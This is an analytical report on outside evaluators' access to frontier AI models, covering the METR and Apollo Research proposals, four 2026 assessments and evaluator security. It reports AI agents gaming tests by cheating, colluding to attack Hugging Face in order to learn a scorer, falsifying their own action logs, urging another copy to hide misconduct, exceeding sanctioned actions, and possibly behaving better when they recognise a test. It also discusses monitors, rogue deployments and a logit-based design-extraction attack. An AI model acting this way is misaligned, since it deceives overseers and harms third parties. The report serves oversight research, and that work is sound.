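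These results support the claim that awareness can hide misconduct, but not all of them support full white-box access. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which a standard interface doesn't allow, but not access to activations, gradients or weights. A company could offer that one function without exposing the rest of the model. Suppressing an internal pattern does require changing activations, but the company can do this on its own servers at an evaluator's request.

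### What Apollo Research and METR are asking for

Apollo Research wants every evaluator who tests for loss of control to receive at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools, and the activations. It also wants any company that steers its own models to make them less aware of tests to give outsiders an equivalent control. The proposal uses the term "white-box", but Charnock and colleagues classify observing activations as grey-box access and only changing them as white-box. AL2 wouldn't satisfy Apollo Research because it doesn't include activations.

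Apollo Research also proposes a parity rule, under which outsiders should get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. The rule keeps up with new methods without anyone having to rewrite a list. But a company that never studies its models' activations wouldn't have to give outsiders access to them, which is why the fixed minimum matters too.

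By autumn, the discussion had moved from testing models to examining the companies that build them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed companies' commitments to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. It proposed organising the work around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. The depth of access can then depend on the claim being tested. For example, if a company claims that its monitoring would catch an agent copying its own weights, an evaluator needs the monitoring system, the logs and permission to stage an attempt, while gradients would probably add little. Activations and training records matter much more if the company claims that a model has no hidden goals.

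On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of AI misbehaviour. A harmful act doesn't by itself show that a model has harmful aims. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* observes that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. An agent that breaks into a server might have misunderstood its permissions, or training might have taught it to get a high score by any means. Both would be serious faults, but they need different remedies.

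The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR says investigators would need. To learn what happened, they would need complete transcripts or the original environments. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, so a company's summary could easily leave out the important ones. To learn whether the models would do it again, investigators would have to run each one involved in the incident under similar conditions. If the break-ins stopped when the instructions explicitly ruled them out, a misunderstanding would be a more likely cause.

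Investigators looking for the cause would also interview staff and search the training data. They could have a language model read training records and flag episodes that resemble the incident. If the model was often rewarded for cheating during training, that would be a strong lead. To test it, the developer could train a version without the suspect data (an ablation), and the investigators would check whether the behaviour disappeared. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower inquiries to provide the basic facts sooner.

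In October, METR extended its proposals from single incidents to all of a company's internal AI development. It wants evidence on alignment, including whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment; on control, meaning whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them; and on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

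Researchers can't settle any of these questions by prompting a model. They would have to check a company's training records for accidental training on chains of thought, and study its engineers' work to see how AI affects research. Even logs may not be enough. METR warned that same month that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as they would any critical security system.

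Six METR employees have access at Anthropic that comes close to these proposals. Channel NewsAsia reports that it roughly matches the access of the company's risk assessment teams, though customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Employee-level access may therefore reveal more than AL3 in some ways and less in others. METR's staff may learn far more about incidents and daily practice than someone studying activations would. But without the architecture, they would find some white-box methods difficult or impossible unless Anthropic ran the analysis for them.

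Two reviews of the same Anthropic report suggest how much access to information matters, separately from access to the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. For its review of the section on automated research, METR also had extensive unpublished data, and it questioned Anthropic's conclusion about the early-warning threshold. The sections cover different subjects, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, reviewers who see only a company's report can check its reasoning but have to take most of its evidence on trust.

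### Where a black box is enough

When a model succeeds at a task, that is convincing evidence of the capability at any depth of access. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network on all 12 attempts, and researchers didn't need to see its activations to conclude that it could. A failure is harder to interpret, because weak prompting, a poor scaffold or deliberate underperformance could each explain it.

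Black-box testing also suits many questions about safeguards. Most people who try to misuse a closed model have only the public interface, so a jailbreak that works there is a real weakness. An evaluator with access to gradients may find more weaknesses, but ordinary attackers may be unable to exploit some of them. Deeper access matters more if the concern is theft, because a thief with the weights isn't limited to the public interface.

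Researchers don't need deep access to detect common misconduct either. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in ordinary test runs. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a few hundred runs are enough to detect it, provided the model doesn't behave better because it recognises the test.

Deeper methods can also mislead, because a steered or fine-tuned model is no longer the one people use. A model steered too strongly may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to any hidden aim. Anyone who reports misconduct in an altered model should therefore show that a random change of similar size doesn't produce the same effect, and should look for signs of the behaviour in the original model.

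Evaluators with more access still need a method for interpreting what they find. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is still immature, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She adds that it is hard to know whether a model that does well on alignment benchmarks has simply learned to game them. Two evaluators with the same employee-level access could read the same transcripts and reach different conclusions. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that other people can judge it.

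Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Deep access can make tests harder to repeat, because outsiders can't easily check a result that depends on a company's internal tools. But if an evaluator finds a problem by studying activations and then writes a prompt that reliably triggers the behaviour, researchers with only black-box access can confirm it.

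## What have outsiders found when given early access?

Four outside assessments from 2026 show what early access has produced. METR took part in all four, one of them with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. The access ranged from ten days of prompting to an on-site investigation of agents that had attacked another company.

### Internal agents at four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR asked whether the agents already working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, with raw chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored these models and how quickly AI was improving. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive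 and opportunity.

METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges to judge the agents' means. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need in order to last.

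The evidence on motive came mostly from real incidents, including public ones, others the companies reported privately, and cheating METR had seen in its own tests. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much the agent had done to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

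The companies' technical information was crucial for assessing opportunity. It showed that none of their best models could carry out a long chain of step-by-step reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching a complicated plot. METR also tested the models on four benchmarks without written reasoning. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. According to METR's *Updates*, tests by outside researchers found new weaknesses in the internal monitoring at Anthropic (published in March 2026) and OpenAI (published in October 2026).

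METR concluded that internal agents in February and March could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR based this judgment on many pieces of indirect evidence, since nobody observed an agent trying to start one. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

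The report describes some monitoring as poor but does not identify the companies concerned, or which companies were most at risk. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected some of its decisions.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its results on software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

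p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces the growth in METR's estimates from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The uncertainty also grew. In November 2025, METR estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was about five times the bottom. For Opus 4.6 the range was 5 to 66 hours, so the top was about 13 times the bottom.

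The method works only if the model solves some tasks and fails others, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest in the set. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 that January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. An estimate for a strong model therefore depends on a small number of long tasks.

Then GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of them. For its evaluation in June 2026, METR had the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also gave it updated answers to questions from the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

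| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

An invented example shows how a few disputed runs can move the estimate so far. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on two-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. Fitting the curve to these two points gives a time horizon of about 10 hours if cheating counts as failure, 28 hours if the cheating runs are left out, and 420 hours if they count as successes. In the last case, success falls only from 80% to 70% as the tasks become eight times as long, so the curve reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task and the estimate is almost entirely extrapolation.

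METR didn't trust any of its three figures, which differed in how they treated attempts where the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures can underrate a model that might have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and the resulting figure was well beyond the range the task set can measure reliably. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

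METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own main test contributed little more than a rough lower bound. Later, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

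OpenAI also told METR about misbehaviour it had found in-house, including attempts to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI was catching and reporting such overt misbehaviour, it would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR said it might worry more about a later model that seemed better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

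This reassurance soon looked too strong. About two weeks after METR published its summary, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. The events don't flatly contradict METR's summary, because METR had praised the monitoring of internal deployments and these agents were taking part in a test. But METR could assess only the incidents that OpenAI had noticed and chosen to share.

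### Ten days with Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on 22 September 2026. It tested whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR gave the model five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

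METR called the evaluation preliminary. It did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify whether Anthropic had stayed within any threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic nonetheless mentioned the outside testing when making such a judgment. The model's system card states that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. That is a modest claim, since results on five tasks would be consistent with a wide range of development speeds across a whole company.

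METR was already examining that speed more directly. Its study of Anthropic's internal research ran from 12 August to 29 October, overlapping with the Opus 5.5 test. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could use, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. From these data, which nobody could have obtained by prompting Opus 5.5, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

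The two findings are closer than they sound. If progress is running at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone raises it to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), slightly short of a doubling. Both inputs are uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence less favourably for Anthropic, writing in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

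In the longer study, METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR still had little confidence in this finding, and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. A shorter visit might have led to a different conclusion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test on a cybersecurity benchmark, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

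For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and they used about $400,000 worth.

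An unreleased research model was responsible for about 95% of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI had not intended to release the research model, which was neither a helpful-only version nor built to demonstrate bad behaviour. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters for the test.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated through the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The benchmark contributed to the attack. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be beaten in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Their reasoning showed that they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, but OpenAI wasn't using one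 that read transcripts.

The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of those active on the board at the time joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, leaving false entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The examples that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the scorer rather than deceive people. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler tampering.

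The investigation improved with each visit. OpenAI had planned for two days, and the first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in, which could easily have missed agents that had helped in other ways. By the third visit, OpenAI had added transcripts from every agent that a simple search could link to the message board. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps.

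The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. They found no lies, but weren't confident they would have noticed any. They also thought they couldn't have done the job in the time they had without AI.

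The agreed scope excluded important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, though OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May.

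They could not run the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it. This kept a dangerous model out of use but ruled out the reruns METR had recommended for such investigations.

LessWrong readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* praised the investigators but criticised the terms they worked under. One called the team much too small and the scope much too narrow, and warned that using GPT-5.6 Sol, a participant in the attack, to analyse it would fail badly if the models really were conspiring. Another argued that the work should not be called independent, because OpenAI could remove material from the report and refuse access next time. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. The criticism of the scope is hard to answer.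 The reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol might be easier to fix, because investigators could repeat part of the analysis with another company's model or an open-weight one. It is unclear from the report whether OpenAI would have allowed this.

The incident is also relevant to METR's warning in May about rogue deployments. Hundreds of these agents pursued a shared project for days without OpenAI's knowledge, seven weeks after METR had predicted that such things would become more plausible. They don't quite fit the definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them itself.

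### Could public testing have found the same things?

Outsiders could have measured some of these abilities without any special access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models since 2023. METR carried out three of them, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' help. Anyone with an ordinary account could have given Opus 5.5 the same five tasks after its release. Early access produced the results sooner, but they would probably have been similar without it.

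A careful customer could also have found much of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, because it was visible in the code the model submitted. But a customer would not have known about the incidents inside OpenAI or been able to compare the model's actions with its raw reasoning.

The Hugging Face investigation depended almost entirely on access. The main model has never been publicly available, and testing only GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered a minor participant. Hugging Face could reconstruct the agents' actions from its own records, but not their reasons. The Decoder described the goal as stealing the test's solutions, but the agents' reasoning suggested they were trying more to learn how the scoring worked. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive, though taking out the impossible tasks might have.

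For the *Frontier Risk Report*, information from the companies seems to have mattered at least as much as access to their models. Benchmarks could show that agents were good at software and poor at stealth, but not how well each company monitored its agents or how often those agents had already misbehaved. METR says the breadth and depth of its access let it reach a conclusion about risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR is assessing its own work, but the conclusion does cover things that public testing can't.

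### Did any finding change a release or a safeguard?

No published account of these four assessments describes a company delaying or changing a release because of what the outsiders found. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published on the same day as METR's summary, reports that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The *Frontier Risk Report* was not tied to any release. OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack on 28 July, a day before it agreed the terms of the outside investigation, so the investigators' findings can't have prompted that decision.

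This doesn't show that companies ignore outsiders. METR did not conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was too dangerous to release, so OpenAI had no such verdict to act on, and companies may make changes without announcing them. Wijk and colleagues say their work partly informed OpenAI's own report on the attack, but they did not review the company's planned fixes and can't say whether their findings influenced any. The findings did reach lawmakers when METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident in September, according to METR.

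The clearest case of a changed safeguard came when the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. OpenAI also said that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified.

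During its early access, the institute found a serious weakness, which apparently led OpenAI to repair it. But the institute could not properly test that final version, so it never confirmed that the repair worked.

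## What are the security risks, and how can they be reduced?

The best-documented security failures at an outside evaluator came from ordinary mistakes with keys and databases, and they did little lasting harm. Theft of a model's weights would be far worse, but companies can mostly prevent it from happening through outsiders by never giving them a copy of the weights. Misuse of models without safeguards and the spread of design secrets between companies are harder to control.

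### What outsiders could leak or misuse

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and the company can't take it back. Research access has already led to one leak. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use this as their example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which they wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators query the model on the developer's own servers, so that evaluators never hold a copy that could leak.

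A thief can also train a copycat model on another model's answers, a method known as distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary interface. Some evaluators could do it more easily than customers because they can see raw chains of thought or token probabilities, which make each answer more useful for training. They also send so many prompts that an extra batch might not look suspicious.

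Detailed outputs can reveal a model's design too. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 research by Carlini and colleagues, who worked out internal details of models from the probabilities that an interface returned. The basic idea is simple linear algebra. Just before it picks a token, a model has condensed the text so far into a list of d numbers, x. It multiplies x by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

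z = Wx.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an internal width, d, of 8,000. For any prompt, the 50,000 scores are then a combination of the same 8,000 patterns. An outsider who collects the scores for 10,000 prompts and counts how many sets are linearly independent will get 8,000, the model's width. Probabilities work almost as well as scores, because their logarithms differ from the scores only by a constant for each prompt, which the outsider can subtract.

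The attack reveals the model's width and something about its last layer, but not the many layers before it. A company can also make the attack much slower while still giving evaluators what they need to study rare behaviour. The evaluator submits an exact output, and the interface returns only that output's probability, which is one number instead of 50,000.

Misuse doesn't require deep access. A helpful-only model answers harmful requests even through the simplest interface, so a dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Someone who stole an honest evaluator's key could do the same.

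Trade secrets can leak through documents or through what evaluators remember. An evaluator who learns at one company that a training method failed might unintentionally steer another company away from it. The risk is real because a few organisations do much of this work. METR, for example, examined models from four competing companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

A test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In August, OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its models went beyond the bounds of outside tests. The incidents involved the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Irregular, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. In the institute's tests, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol twice took unsanctioned actions involving real accounts and services, although the task didn't require it. Hurel and colleagues mostly set aside misbehaviour by models and focus on people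 who abuse access or make mistakes. That now looks like a gap in their list, because a badly isolated test can make an evaluator the source of an attack.

### Two attacks on METR

Evaluators are attractive targets because they hold keys to models that attackers can't buy. METR (2026), which described two incidents in unusual detail, sorts its material by sensitivity. Keys and unpublished results for public models rank fairly low. METR treats anything from private models, hidden chains of thought or models without safeguards as sensitive, and secrets such as architectures, training methods, release dates and internal incidents as highly sensitive. Only staff who need sensitive or highly sensitive material are supposed to have access to it.

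In March 2026, a METR researcher with no access to such material was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher meant the server to require a Google login, but a flaw in the largely AI-written app silently switched off the login check, and anyone on the internet could get in for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for words associated with AI agents. The attacker then prompted an agent to reveal the key that connected it to its model, and added their own login so they could return. Over three weeks, they used the stolen key to run public models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

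METR missed the theft partly because its own work uses so many tokens. At $50 per million tokens, roughly the public price of GPT-6 Astra, $600,000 buys 12 billion tokens. METR's time-horizon test of a single model could use up to 16 billion. Staff were also used to spurious error messages about rate limits, and not all of them could see on the usage dashboard which requests had hit those limits. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so it didn't see the extra usage on a bill, and there was no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

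Once METR realised what had happened, it revoked the researcher's access, shut down the server, replaced the exposed credentials and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the AI company concerned. The security consultancy Calif checked METR's findings, and METR found no sign that the attacker had obtained anything beyond the one key. METR then tightened its rules on keeping credentials on personal machines, began requiring a security review before researchers put apps online, and added spending alerts where it could.

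The second incident began in early May, when someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords on login services, scanned new servers and sent staff fraudulent messages.

Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through its public website for reading transcripts. The queries were supposed to return only public data, but a bug made unpublished results accessible. The database was not supposed to hold anything sensitive, but METR had mistakenly stored some outputs from sensitive models there.

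The attackers probed this part of the site in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or took any private data. To take data, they would have had to exploit the bug, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing an error, which METR considers highly unlikely. METR had taken down nearly all its public services after the warning, but it restored this one a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward.

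METR now runs its public websites on systems separate from its internal ones. It has hired a head of security, shut down servers it no longer needed, made its credentials expire sooner and started monitoring for unusual key use. It also did a first scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during them.

As far as METR knows, nobody took sensitive or highly sensitive material in either incident. This is mainly METR's own assessment, though Calif independently checked the March findings. METR's internal barriers worked in March because the affected researcher had no sensitive access and so held no sensitive keys, but they partly failed in May because someone had put data where the barriers didn't protect it. If the March key had been for a helpful-only model, the attacker could have used that model for three weeks.

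### Architecture secrets and the OpenAI dismissals

Companies are especially protective of a model's architecture, the design of its network. Anthropic withholds it even from METR because the company considers the risk of a leak high, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. But architecture also matters to safety, because a new design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally may leave less written reasoning for a monitor to read.

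In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid such designs. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, shared a link to it with colleagues and helped write a similar proposal. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a letter that recent changes had made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit.

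OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security team asked Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

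OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying its investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

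The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, for which METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

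Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right or show that any secret reached the press through METR or Redwood Research. But the dispute may already have made outside investigations harder. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and investigators depend on such conversations. He wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. An approved channel and a written list of permitted subjects would also give a company firmer grounds to act against anyone who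 ignored them.

A company can sometimes disclose the facts that matter for safety without revealing the model's design. For example, it could state how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and provide tests to check this. This wouldn't be enough for researchers who want to judge whether the next design will be harder to monitor.

### Which kinds of access are riskiest?

Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of different kinds of access after holding three workshops and consulting individual experts, with 39 people taking part in total. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means the access makes the attack easier but isn't the main route, and a low rating means it contributes little or only indirectly. A dash means they gave no rating.

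| Access to | Model theft | Reconstruction of methods | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
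| Settings and system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and scaffolds | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

The original matrix also rates weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to cause real harm. Only permission to change a model's internals gets a high rating, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest kind of access overall. Someone who can alter the weights could insert a backdoor or remove safety training, and if the altered model reached the public, every user would be exposed. Their list of protections has no separate entry for tampering, but a company could prevent most of the danger by letting evaluators change only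 an isolated copy and deleting it afterwards.

The paper's matrix is a useful checklist of risks but a poor guide to their likelihood. It puts prompting a model with safeguards and prompting a helpful-only version without them in the same category, so it can't show how much more dangerous the helpful-only version is. It also has no rating for stolen credentials under tools and scaffolds, although the paper lists them as a risk of that access elsewhere. In March, for example, METR lost its key because an agent revealed it.

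*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) rates threats to remote evaluation from 1 to 5 on the resources they take and on how much they depend on someone's intent. A key accidentally posted online scores 1 on both scales, while espionage by a state scores 5 on both. Phishing for an evaluator's login scores 2 for resources and 4 for intent. METR's incidents were of the kind that take few resources, which is a reason to fix basic faults first. State espionage still shouldn't be dismissed, since a state that succeeded might leave no sign.

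### What each protection stops

Giving outside researchers access only through an application programming interface (API) keeps the weights on the company's servers but still allows some deep tests. It does little to stop distillation or misuse of a helpful-only model, and anyone who steals a researcher's API key gets the same access as the researcher.

Limiting how fast data can leave the server also makes a model's weights harder to steal. If a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, a thief with a connection of one megabyte per second could copy it in less than 12 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying would take about three years, but the connection could still carry about 2,500 tokens of text per second. The same limit would severely slow work that requires raw activations. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, sending them takes two seconds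 per token. Evaluators who study a model's internals would therefore have to run most of their analysis on the company's servers.

On-site work goes further, because evaluators use the company's machines and never need to store sensitive data on their own. Tlaie and Farrell called it the preferred option in March 2025 but considered it infeasible at the time, mainly because governments might treat inspections by foreigners as espionage. They thought voluntary visits could work, and METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI has since supported this. Evaluators can still remember what they see, though, and they may learn more than they need from casual conversation. Companies limit this in different ways. ITPro reports that OpenAI's four outside assessors can use source code, checkpoints and training data, but Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can't access the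 company's Slack messages.

Codenames and information barriers limit what one careless or dishonest person can reveal. METR gives each unreleased model an animal name, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs, and METR makes a secret copy of its software for each evaluation. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

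Staff can easily let confidential information slip. A meeting title may appear on the screen outside a room, or a bet on a public prediction market may reveal inside knowledge. If staff deny having access to one company's model but refuse to comment on another's, a listener can guess that they have access to the second. Codenames won't stop an attacker who gets into the files, and barriers work only if staff put every file in the right place. Even with barriers, someone who works with two rival companies will remember what they learned at each, though an evaluator could assign different people to each company.

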